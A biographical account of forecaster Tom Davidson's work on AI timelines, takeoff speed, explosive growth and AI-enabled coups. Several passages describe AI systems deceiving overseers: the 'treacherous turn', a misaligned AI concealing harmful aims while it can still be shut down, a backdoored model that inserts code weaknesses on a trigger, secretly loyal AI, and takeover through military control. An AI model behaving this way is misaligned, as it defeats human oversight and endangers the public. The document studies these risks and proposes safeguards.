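# Tom Davidson: career and research from Open Philanthropy to Forethought

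## Education, teaching and the start at Open Philanthropy

Tom Davidson is a researcher based in Britain who forecasts when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, and who might use it to seize power. He is a senior research fellow at Forethought, a small research group he co-founded. People read his work partly because a very large charitable funder wanted it to help decide where to give money, and partly because he puts numbers on his assumptions, so sceptics can see which ones to dispute.

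Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. AI timelines are forecasts of when AGI, or AI with comparable effects, will arrive. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more, and the speed of takeoff is how long that takes. Explosive growth means the world economy growing about ten times faster than it did over the past century. In a May 2023 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Davidson illustrated this by saying that the fifty years of change between the clumsy computers of 1970 and a modern laptop would happen in five.

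### Oxford, an east London school and BridgeU

Davidson earned a first-class master's degree in physics and philosophy at Oxford, according to Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page. He then taught science at a non-selective state school in east London through Teach First, a charity that places graduates in schools in poorer areas and trains them on the job. He next worked as a data scientist at BridgeU, an education technology startup. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, gave the jobs in that order. Open Philanthropy's 2020 announcement of new staff listed BridgeU first, presumably because it was more recent. Davidson joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in January 2020, the first firm date in his career.

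Davidson worked in data science at BridgeU between teaching and AI research. When Rodriguez asked whether he had at some point decided to leave teaching and try to work on AI full time, he said that was right and didn't mention BridgeU. He did not say whether he took the data science role as preparation for AI work or simply as a job.

Davidson had been listening to the 80,000 Hours podcast and reading around the subject. He came to think that the arguments for AI risk, and for longtermism (the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now), were "plausible enough that it was worth leaving teaching". That is a fairly low bar, because he only needed to think the arguments had a decent chance of being right about something very large.

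He left partway through the academic year, when teachers don't normally leave, and felt he was abandoning his pupils. In 2023 he still felt bad about it, but said "I don't unambiguously regret it" because he had reached the work he was then doing much earlier than he otherwise would have.

### Doubts about the case for AI risk

The first argument Davidson encountered was the one in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues, roughly, that an AI system might go from modest ability to far beyond the human level in a short time. It would then be so far ahead of every rival, human or machine, that nobody could stop it, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Its goals might not be good, because it is hard to specify what humans want. Developers could not count on spotting the problem in advance, since a clever system with bad goals would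 behave well while it was weak and change course once it was strong. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn". Davidson found the argument plausible enough when he read it, but he was not sure what to do with it.

Then he read two critiques that made the case look weaker than he had realised, and he felt "a little bit disillusioned". He placed both in 2020, but *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) is dated 25 May 2019. Tom Adamczewski, who did the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that Bostrom's conclusion depends on the sudden jump in capabilities, and that newer arguments for worrying about AI had quietly dropped that premise.

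The jump matters so much because, if progress is gradual, the leading system has near-equals to contend with. Earlier, weaker systems will also presumably try to deceive people and get caught, which gives developers a chance to learn by trial and error. The newer arguments did not depend on the jump. Some held that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) could slowly reduce the influence of human values on the future, while others pointed to misuse or to war between great powers. But Adamczewski noted that their proponents had generally worked them out in less detail than Bostrom had his, and that it was not clear which of them had persuaded the people who gave AI priority.

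Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, complained more broadly that the classic arguments rely on fuzzy concepts and toy thought experiments, and that they had received far too little scrutiny given the money and careers people had committed because of them. He explained his criticisms at length in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

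Two of Garfinkel's points bear on Davidson's later views. The first was that machine learning might capture human preferences even if nobody can write them down, since it already produces systems that do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising a face. Bostrom's readers had often supposed the opposite, that preferences too subtle to write down would also be too subtle for a machine to follow. The second was that even if most possible goals would lead an AI system to grab power, it does not follow that the systems people actually build will probably do so, because that depends on the process that selects the design. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers do not build them that way. Garfinkel still supported the growth of AI safety as a field and thought it among the best things to work on.

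In February 2020, a few weeks into his new job assessing such arguments, Davidson and Alexis Carlier examined an objection by the economist Robin Hanson to a scenario described by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems pursue imperfect proxies for human goals and gradually gain influence until humans no longer control events. Hanson saw this as a case of a problem economists have studied extensively, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose interests differ and whom the principal cannot fully monitor. The agent typically gains something extra, called an "agency rent". Hanson thought Christiano's scenario implied apocalyptically large rents, and that anyone who expected the AI case to differ so radically from the known ones needed to argue for it.

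Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, raised this point with Christiano, who thought ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario. In that scenario, the damage comes later, when AI systems use the wealth and influence they have built up to shape the future or to fight humans for it. Economists' models measure how much an agent can extract, but don't cover what it does next. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing literature neither refutes Christiano's scenario nor is very informative about it, because its models describe different situations and small changes in their assumptions change the results. They thought new models designed for AI could show how large the rents might be.

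Hanson replied that one can complain about unproven assumptions in any area of theory, and that the burden of argument had not shifted. Another commenter, Wei Dai, questioned whether competing agents would earn any rents at all, and the two researchers weakened their claim from "agents will extract some rent" to "agents could extract some rent". The remaining result answers an objection to Christiano's scenario but gives no reason to expect the scenario.

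Over the next two or three years Davidson came to accept what he called "somewhat adjusted versions" of Bostrom's argument. He illustrated his version in the 2023 interview by asking Rodriguez to imagine an AI system that solves mathematical problems. Its developers reward accurate answers. Because it does better with more freedom, they let it search the internet, then plan its own approach. This training might produce a system that aims to satisfy the people it works for, or one that aims only to get the answer right, and both would earn the same rewards. The second kind of system would know that people do not want it to hurt anyone, and would avoid doing so in any obvious way for as long as they could shut it down. Davidson added that he meant this as an illustration and did not think that particular chain of events likely.

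In this version, Garfinkel is right about subtle preferences, and the system understands what humans want. But it may not care about what they want, and its good behaviour is poor evidence that it does. Since competing developers would also keep going while the evidence stayed ambiguous, Davidson thought it quite plausible that "we just really dropped the ball".

The takeover scenario does not require a sudden jump in AI ability either, but it does require fast progress. Davidson said the risk becomes much more intense if AI goes from notably below human ability to well above it within about a year, because developers who have several years with half-competent systems can notice small misdeeds and correct them. Adamczewski's objection therefore still stands, but its force depends on how long takeoff lasts, which one can try to estimate. In 2022 Davidson had put the chance that AI takes control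 from humanity by 2070 at a bit above 10 per cent. By May 2023 he thought he would say close to 20, because powerful AI now seemed more likely and closer, with less time to prepare.

### A funder's question

Open Philanthropy, where he did this thinking, distributes donors' money, most of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion. The organisation chooses causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and how much difference more money could make.

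Those questions have no agreed answers for many of the causes it compares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, used the example of chickens in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance next to humans, others think they count for a good deal, and whether to fund farm animal welfare depends heavily on who is right.

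The arrival date of advanced AI is a question of the same kind. If AI might transform the world within twenty years, reducing its risks urgently needs money, and few other donors were offering any. If it is a century off, funding malaria nets looks better by comparison. Davidson's Open Philanthropy staff page described his research as an input into decisions about how much capital should go to AI risk relative to other areas. The organisation recommended over $200 million of grants in 2019 and thought it reasonably likely that more than half of its available capital would eventually go to improving the long-term future.

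Open Philanthropy called this kind of research "worldview investigations". Its plan for 2019 was to identify debatable beliefs that drove its choice of causes, examine the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. The example it gave was the belief that there is a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036. "Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is defined by AI's effects, whereas AGI is defined by ability. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on AI risk, so its analysts were examining a belief their employer had acted on. Inviting outside criticism was a sensible precaution, and Open Philanthropy said it would consider it a major benefit if the work changed its own mind.

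The work went slowly, and Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it had been much harder than expected, "and we expected it to be challenging". The questions spanned several fields, and no single field's methods suited them. Analysts had to get up to speed on several literatures without becoming expert in any, spend a lot of time getting comments from experts, and repeatedly decide how thoroughly to investigate each sub-question. The team had begun with a range of questions about AI risk, but as its estimates of how long each would take went up, it dropped all but the question of whether there is a strong case that transformative AI is reasonably likely within the next couple of decades.

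Davidson was the only person added to this work in that round of hiring, and Karnofsky still considered it a very hard area to hire for. Davidson's degree in physics and philosophy was probably decent preparation. He told Open Philanthropy that he found it difficult to disentangle "empirical claims, machine learning theory, and broad methodological principles", but enjoyed trying.

Three of the reports on timelines were public by the next annual review, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, in which Karnofsky listed one each by Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Davidson. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had joined in 2018, asked how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. Open Philanthropy's *Joe Carlsmith* page has "Worldview Investigations" in his job title, which makes him the colleague most clearly on the team. He later wrote about whether AI systems might seek power at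 human expense.

Cotra asked when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative model. Her report was part of the same programme, but her job was broader. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ajeya Cotra* page, she joined as a research analyst in July 2016, worked on questions including housing costs and cage-free eggs, and later led the grants for technical AI safety. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in early 2021, she said she was trying to work out how much the "last long-termist dollar" could reduce existential risk.

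Lukas Finnveden later joined the team from the Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022, according to Forethought's page on him) with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They asked whether AGI would make it possible to fix a society's values or institutions in place for an extremely long time. Finnveden later worked with Davidson again, on AI-enabled coups.

David Roodman was not on the team, though he is often mentioned alongside it. From 2015, Open Philanthropy employed him to review evidence on empirical questions, such as whether alcohol taxes save lives, and one of its later newsletters listed him among the researchers who compare causes in global health and wellbeing. Karnofsky also mentioned his report separately from the three on AI. Roodman had used a single mathematical model to ask what all of economic history implies about future growth. Davidson took up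 that question when he moved from studying when AGI would arrive to studying how it would affect the economy.

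## Reports on AI timelines, economic growth and takeoff speed, 2020 to 2023

Davidson wrote three long reports at Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he published one on when AGI might arrive and another on whether it could make the world economy grow explosively. The third, published in 2023, was about how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it.

### Estimating the arrival of AGI from past failures

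In the first report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what probability a person with very limited information should give to AGI by 2036, the year in the belief that Open Philanthropy wanted to test. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year, this person learns only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet.

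One way to answer is to use a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and treats every value of that chance as equally likely at the outset. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gives a chance of about 20 per cent that AGI arrives by 2036.

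Davidson thought this was much too high because of where the rule starts. It implies a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of trying and 91 per cent within ten years, which nobody who knew how long ambitious research takes should have believed in 1956. So he replaced the 50 per cent with a number that users choose for themselves, the first-trial probability p. In the version he mostly used, the chance of success after n failed trials is

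1/(n + 1/p)

Suppose p is 1/300, his central estimate. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379. The chance of success within those 16 years is therefore 16/379, or about 4 per cent.

The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI surprisingly little, from 1/300 to 1/364. On their own, they therefore can't justify giving AGI by 2036 a probability much below 5 per cent. Someone who gives such a low probability must have expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. This was probably more useful than the exact percentage to a funder deciding whether to take the possibility seriously.

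The choice of p matters more than any other input. To estimate it, Davidson looked at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had deliberately set out to build, and found 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. He also considered how rarely inventions transform work and society. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, but called all his arguments for them fairly weak.

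His overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8 per cent, double the figure in the example, because as well as counting years he counted growth in the total amount of research done and in the computing power used to develop AI. Both were rising fast, so many more trials would fit into the years to 2036. Counting research gave a central estimate of 8 per cent, and counting computing power gave 15 per cent. He then averaged over these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible. Inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent by 2036, and his central estimate for 2100 was 20 per cent.

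Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several breakthroughs in sequence, to address the objection that a constant yearly chance makes no sense in that case. These models gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about 50 years their estimates were within a factor of two of the constant-chance model's, because they contain no information about how many steps remain.

A harder objection to answer is that the method ignores how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which many people would consider the best evidence available. Davidson listed this weakness himself, and answered that the result is a prior, a starting point that people should adjust in light of such evidence. One academic reviewer said he would not bet money on the conclusions and objected to reducing so much uncertainty to a single probability. Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin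 with the simplest version, and agreed that it was only one perspective on the question.

In 2021 he expected the missing evidence to lower the near-term figures, since AI systems were nowhere near AGI. By December 2026 that evidence pushed them strongly up. Although 2036 is still ten years away, an 8 per cent chance of AGI by then now looks far too low.

### Whether AI could make the economy grow explosively

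In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether economists can be confident that the world economy will keep growing at about 3 per cent a year until 2100. He set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 per cent a year. Confidence in steady growth would have been a reason to dismiss early dates for AGI altogether, because it would imply that AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster is not coming this century.

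Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2 per cent a year for about 150 years, but over the past 10,000 years growth in world output has sped up. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. Roodman fitted a curve to this longer record that reaches infinite output by 2047. Nobody takes that literally, but it raises the question of why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up.

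Davidson's explanation starts from the fact that any number of factories can use the same idea at once. If you double the workers and machines, you can make twice as much of everything. If you also double the stock of ideas, output more than doubles. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth accelerated.

This loop broke around 1880. Families in the industrialising countries had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output raised incomes instead of increasing the population. The number of researchers still grew, but it no longer rose automatically with output, and new ideas were getting harder to find. Growth settled at a roughly constant rate. If AI could do everything human workers do, including research, society could spend its extra output on more AI workers, which would restart the loop.

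The historical evidence for this feedback loop is weaker than the logic behind it. Davidson cited work by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions that had been isolated from one another for about 10,000 years. By 1500, the regions that had started with more people had better technology, in exactly the order the theory predicts. But five regions is a small sample, and estimates of ancient output are very uncertain. Many economists think growth jumped once, around the industrial revolution, instead of speeding up throughout history. Davidson thought the feedback loop was probably an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

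Economists' forecasts also counted against his view. In the survey he used, all the experts thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. He pointed out that they did not specialise in such long forecasts, and that the survey had shown them data only from 1900 onwards and had not mentioned AI. These limitations weaken the survey as evidence against him.

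Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later assessed nine of the economic objections in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). One was that ideas keep getting harder to find. To assess it, they used a standard growth model in which growth accelerates if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first measures the returns to research, which they took to be about 0.32 for the United States. The second measures how much output rises when the economy adds more machines and AI workers, and would be 1 if doubling them doubled output. The second number only has to exceed 0.68, so growth can accelerate even with steeply diminishing returns to research.

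They also found that explosive growth doesn't strictly require new ideas. They estimated that if AI software became as efficient as the brain, the computing power to match one human worker would cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. An economy that invested at least a fifth of its income could then add AI workers quickly enough to grow by more than 30 per cent a year.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. When one part of the economy becomes far more productive, its prices fall and people spend a larger share of their money on the parts that haven't improved. This is why progress in computers has not made the whole economy grow faster. An economist who reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy calculated that even if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50 per cent. Davidson made the same calculation with what he understood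 to be a standard value for how easily one task can substitute for another, and got a fourfold increase. In both cases, the increase eventually stops unless AI takes over the remaining tasks too. So the disagreement is largely about whether, and how quickly, AI will become able to do practically everything.

Other limits would apply even then, such as land, energy, regulation, the time physical experiments take, and people's preference for human carers. Erdil and Besiroglu complained that many such objections are not quantified, so it is unclear whether they would limit growth to 25 per cent or to 5. They took regulation seriously but thought that using it to block growth would generally require lasting global cooperation. They thought there was about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Open Philanthropy supported their work and Davidson commented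 on it, so it is not a wholly independent check on his.

Davidson gave two figures for the probability of explosive growth by 2100. In the main text he put it at more than 10 per cent, combining a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows. In an appendix he put the overall probability at about 30 per cent. The two figures are compatible because the first is only a lower bound. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30 per cent as conditional on advanced AI being developed, but Davidson gave it as the overall probability.

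He doubted that explosive growth would come within 20 years of his writing, partly because the economist William Nordhaus had looked for early signs of it in American data and mostly found none. The world economy has since kept growing at an ordinary pace, as both he and his critics expected.

### The compute-centric takeoff model

The growth report is about what happens once AI can replace workers. Davidson's next project was to estimate how long AI would take to go from being very useful to being able to replace workers. He thought the risk of an AI takeover depended heavily on the length of this transition.

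In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured takeoff as the time between AI being able to readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and 100 per cent, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. He was therefore measuring what AI could do, and actual use might lag well behind.

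Three things make larger training runs possible: more money, better chips and better algorithms. Davidson combined them into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computing operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's model links the share of tasks AI can perform to the effective compute used in the largest training run. Effective compute measures computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, so if algorithms become ten times as efficient, one operation counts as ten. His best guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 per cent of them.

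Davidson based that guess on rough comparisons. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests a gap of nearly 100,000 times. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans, which he admitted to "extrapolating heroically", suggests a gap closer to 100 times. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

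As AI takes over part of AI research, human researchers can concentrate on the rest. If AI automates a fraction x of the tasks and only keeps pace with humans on each, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If there are far more AI workers than human ones, the factor can be as high as 1/(1 − x)³, where the cube reflects Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Automating a fifth of the tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to about 2, and automating half speeds it up by a factor of 2 to 8. Faster research improves chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more research. Automation also grows the economy, which leaves more money to spend on training.

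Davidson built up his estimate in stages:

| Calculation | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Growing human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Growing human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| Full model, including AI's help with research | 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 3 |

The last step shortens the estimate for two reasons. In runs where AGI is fairly easy to build, the gap between 20 and 100 per cent cannot be very large. And in some runs AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so it is already moving fast at the 20 per cent mark. The exact median was 2.9 years, and the middle 80 per cent of runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Epoch AI, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website where people can enter their own numbers.

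Davidson's personal median, after adjusting for things the model leaves out, was also three years. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the same estimate as roughly a couple of years. He expected the step from AGI to AI far beyond human ability to take less than another year.

The model assumes that AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows, and that the methods of the time would reach AGI if developers improved and scaled them enough. Progress might instead come in a sudden jump. Some researchers think this happened in evolution, when brains only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's turned out to be capable of science.

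In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023), a post about the draft, Davidson estimated a probability of about 6 per cent that AI would make a substantial jump around the human level, meaning more than ten years' worth of progress at once. He said this had not been the main focus of his research. He also argued that smooth progress can be dangerously fast. Leaving such jumps aside, he still put the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compared fast but smooth progress to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are also gradual if you look at them a millimetre at a time.

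This partly answers Adamczewski's objection that the classic argument for AI risk needs a sudden jump. But people can still disagree about the model's inputs, and some of these strongly affect its results. Davidson's median assumption was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations, which some safety researchers thought was far too many. Lowering this to 10³¹ raised his estimated probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year from about 25 to about 40 per cent.

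In Davidson's model, if the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff makes AGI arrive sooner, because AI that can help with research must then appear earlier. Making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years. If AGI is easier to build, however, it arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster.

The model also put the median date for AGI at 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's report, although it used the same assumptions about how much computation AGI needs. The difference came mainly from higher spending and from AI's contribution to its own development. In the January post, Davidson thought AGI was unlikely by 2030. Both forecasts now look too late. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers and doing a growing share of their research, so the feedback he modelled is under way. Nobody yet knows how long the whole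 takeoff will last, and Davidson returned to that question in his later models of automated AI research.

### The risk of takeover and improvements after training

Davidson put the chance of an AI takeover by 2070 at a bit above 10 per cent in 2022 and close to 20 per cent a year later. Neither estimate came from the takeoff model. He reached the first by spending a morning working through his probabilities, and the second was what he told 80,000 Hours he would probably say if he did it again. The increase therefore shows little more than the direction in which his opinion was moving.

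The scenario behind it is close to the model, though. Within 10 to 15 years, possibly sooner, AI makes AI researchers about five times as productive. Soon afterwards it can do all the computer-based work at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The chips used to train such a system could then run perhaps 100 million copies of it. Davidson thought a thousandfold improvement in a year was a conservative estimate of what would follow unless people deliberately slowed down. If the systems had goals of their own that more power would help them achieve, he did not think humans could stop them by that stage. He was not sure how they would gain power, but thought control of military equipment would probably be decisive.

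In October 2023, Davidson published an article in the *Journal of Democracy* called *The Danger of Runaway AI*, about AI systems escaping human control.

Two months later he published a paper with Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas on improving AI models after their original training, a kind of progress that is easy to miss if you only track the size of training runs. Developers can teach a finished model to use tools such as a web browser, prompt it better, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. To compare these techniques, the researchers estimated how much computation the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most of the techniques they surveyed, it would have needed more than five times as much, and for some more than 20 times. Any extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run.

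They took these figures from published results and ran no experiments of their own, and a technique that helps a lot on one test may help little on another. But if such large gains are this cheap, people other than the original developer can achieve them, and a safety test at release may underestimate what the same model can do a year later.

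## The move to Forethought and the work on AI-enabled coups

There is little public record of Davidson's career for more than a year after the December 2023 paper. Forethought lists ten articles by him dated between 1 March and 15 April 2025, so he was presumably already working on some of them in 2024.

### Leaving Open Philanthropy

At some point he was also a research scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Forethought's biography of him mentions the post but doesn't give dates or describe his work. The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, so he probably worked there around 2024.

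It is also unclear when he left Open Philanthropy. Forethought says it started in mid-2024 and names four co-founders: Davidson, Max Dalton, Amrit Sidhu-Brar and William MacAskill, a philosopher known for his work on longtermism. But Davidson's speaker biography for EA Global Bay Area 2025, an effective altruism conference, still listed him at Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had "been setting up" Forethought with the other three. He may have moved gradually, or the conference may have used an old biography. Sources also differ on his last title at Open Philanthropy. Some list him as an analyst and others, including Forethought, as a senior research fellow.

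Forethought launched publicly in March 2025 as a self-described "macrostrategy" group, studying the broadest questions about how humanity should handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Its founders thought AI might be doing most AI research within two to eight years, and that society was not prepared for what could follow. They wanted to address problems other than misaligned AI, such as new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings and the risk of dictatorship. They also wanted to work out what a very good future would look like, because they thought avoiding catastrophe was not enough.

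The founders cited Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team and the Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed in 2024, as models for Forethought. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson said they hoped people would see Forethought as the institute's successor. They planned to stay small, hire from the handful of people with the best records on such questions, and let senior researchers choose their subjects. Two wealthy donors, whom Forethought did not name, had funded it until about March 2026, and it was looking for another $1 million to $2 million.

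### From the speed of AI progress to control over it

Davidson's research on takeoff led fairly directly to his new subject. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the first company to automate that work gets a large boost, and a lead of a few months could become a very big gap in ability. Automation would also remove an informal safeguard. Hundreds of people help build a leading model, and any of them might notice and report an attempt to make it serve one person. If AI systems did their jobs, a single executive could decide how to build the next model without anyone else knowing.

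His views on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, also played a part. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that he thought AI would most likely be fairly easy to align, with small problems along the way. That made him more interested in what people might do with an AI system that obeys them.

He thought few others had worked on this because researchers had generally considered an AI takeover more likely than a human one, and also worse, since a human ruler, however selfish, might still do something worthwhile with the future. He also thought people had worried that discussing the subject would lead to accusations against individuals. He gave Finnveden much of the credit for his ideas, and said Shulman had been discussing the problem for years.

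### Why rulers need other people

In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a long report on how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately, even in an established democracy. They thought heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies were the most likely to try. Hadshar also worked with Davidson on several of his papers about the speed of AI progress.

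Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on others. They need soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people have some power to refuse. Davidson gave AXRP the example of Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Armed forces in mature democracies are also strongly committed to the law. More than 200 military coups succeeded worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, but very few were in such countries.

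AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Making them more productive would not be enough, because a leader would still need their cooperation until machines could do everything they do.

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much labour this could involve, using Carlsmith's earlier research on the brain. Epoch AI had projected that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Carlsmith's estimates for the human brain ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched people for each unit of computation, the company could run between

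10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies at once. For comparison, they cited an estimate that about 20 million people work full time in research and development worldwide. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computation the brain does, and the condition that AI matches people is a demanding one. The military scenarios also need robots that can replace soldiers, which were far beyond the technology of 2025.

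### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

The most straightforward danger is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI follow presidential orders, perhaps during a crisis when there is pressure to deploy it quickly. Its developers might train it to obey both the president and the law without deciding which takes priority. Davidson thought that an army of robots loyal to the president would violate the intent of the US constitution, but he was not confident that the text rules it out, since the framers had no reason to consider the possibility.

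Some of the difficulty remains even if everyone means well. Leaders have legitimate authority, and AI systems will sometimes lack the information to judge whether an order is legal. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires.

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while covertly advancing one person's interests. Researchers at Anthropic have demonstrated a crude version, a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. Davidson thought that thorough testing would probably expose such behaviour in the models of 2025. He was concerned about later systems, which would be better at hiding it and might help build their own successors. A loyalty planted in one system could then spread to all its successors, including those that governments and armies use.

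The third danger is exclusive access. If only a few people can use the most capable AI, they get better advice on strategy, better cyber capabilities and more research than anyone who might oppose them. Exclusive access also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to create, because those few people could use their AI to find political arguments for AI that obeys them, or to hide an AI system's loyalties from less well-equipped inspectors.

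A president can demand loyal AI openly and present the demand as legitimate, but a company leader would probably have to act in secret. Davidson told AXRP that somebody could discover the deception years later by running a new test on an old model. Armies will also use hundreds of different AI systems in complicated combinations, and a company might be unable to control them all. Davidson acknowledged that this makes the company scenario more speculative.

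### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues mainly proposed countering open loyalty with clear rules, agreed before anyone has a reason to break them. Under these rules, AI systems would follow the law, government AI would not serve a party's interests, and no single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also recommended that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that developers write such rules into their contracts with governments and their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model is meant to behave. They wanted developers to publish the specifications so that outsiders could spot gaps, such as an unresolved conflict between obeying the president and obeying the law.

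The safeguards against secret loyalty are more technical. Developers should inspect their models and the training data and code that produced them, and should have security that stops even senior executives from tampering with a model. Existing security at AI companies concentrates on preventing theft, but someone could plant a loyalty by changing a model without stealing it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson added that companies could deposit copies of their models with a trusted body, which could re-examine them when better tests exist.

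To prevent exclusive access, developers would share their best systems with several groups that can check one another. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company could, for example, give access to 100 of its employees, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the courts. He also wanted to restrict "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction because they have no safeguards. As he understood it, employees at leading companies could get these models fairly easily, and he thought they should use them only for testing.

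This put him at odds with people who wanted a single, tightly controlled AI project because they thought it would be easier to make safe. Davidson preferred two or three regulated projects, since each could check the others' models for secret loyalties. He did not think the argument supported ten projects, or publishing the most powerful models for anyone to download.

An obvious weakness is that a leader who wants power may remove the safeguards. Davidson replied that hardly anyone sets out to stage a coup. He expected people to seek a little more influence at each step, and to consider seizing power only once it was within reach. Safeguards that cause little inconvenience might therefore survive and keep a leader from reaching that point. This is plausible for company leaders who mostly want to get things done, but the safeguards offer much less protection against a head of state who is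 already dismantling checks on their power.

### The 10 per cent estimate

In April 2025 Davidson told 80,000 Hours that any estimate of how likely such a coup was would be made up, but that he could not confidently put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States below 1 per cent. In July he guessed that the chance for the United States over the next 30 years was about 10 per cent, in an interview with Gus Docker published as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). Without AI he would have said about 2 per cent, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

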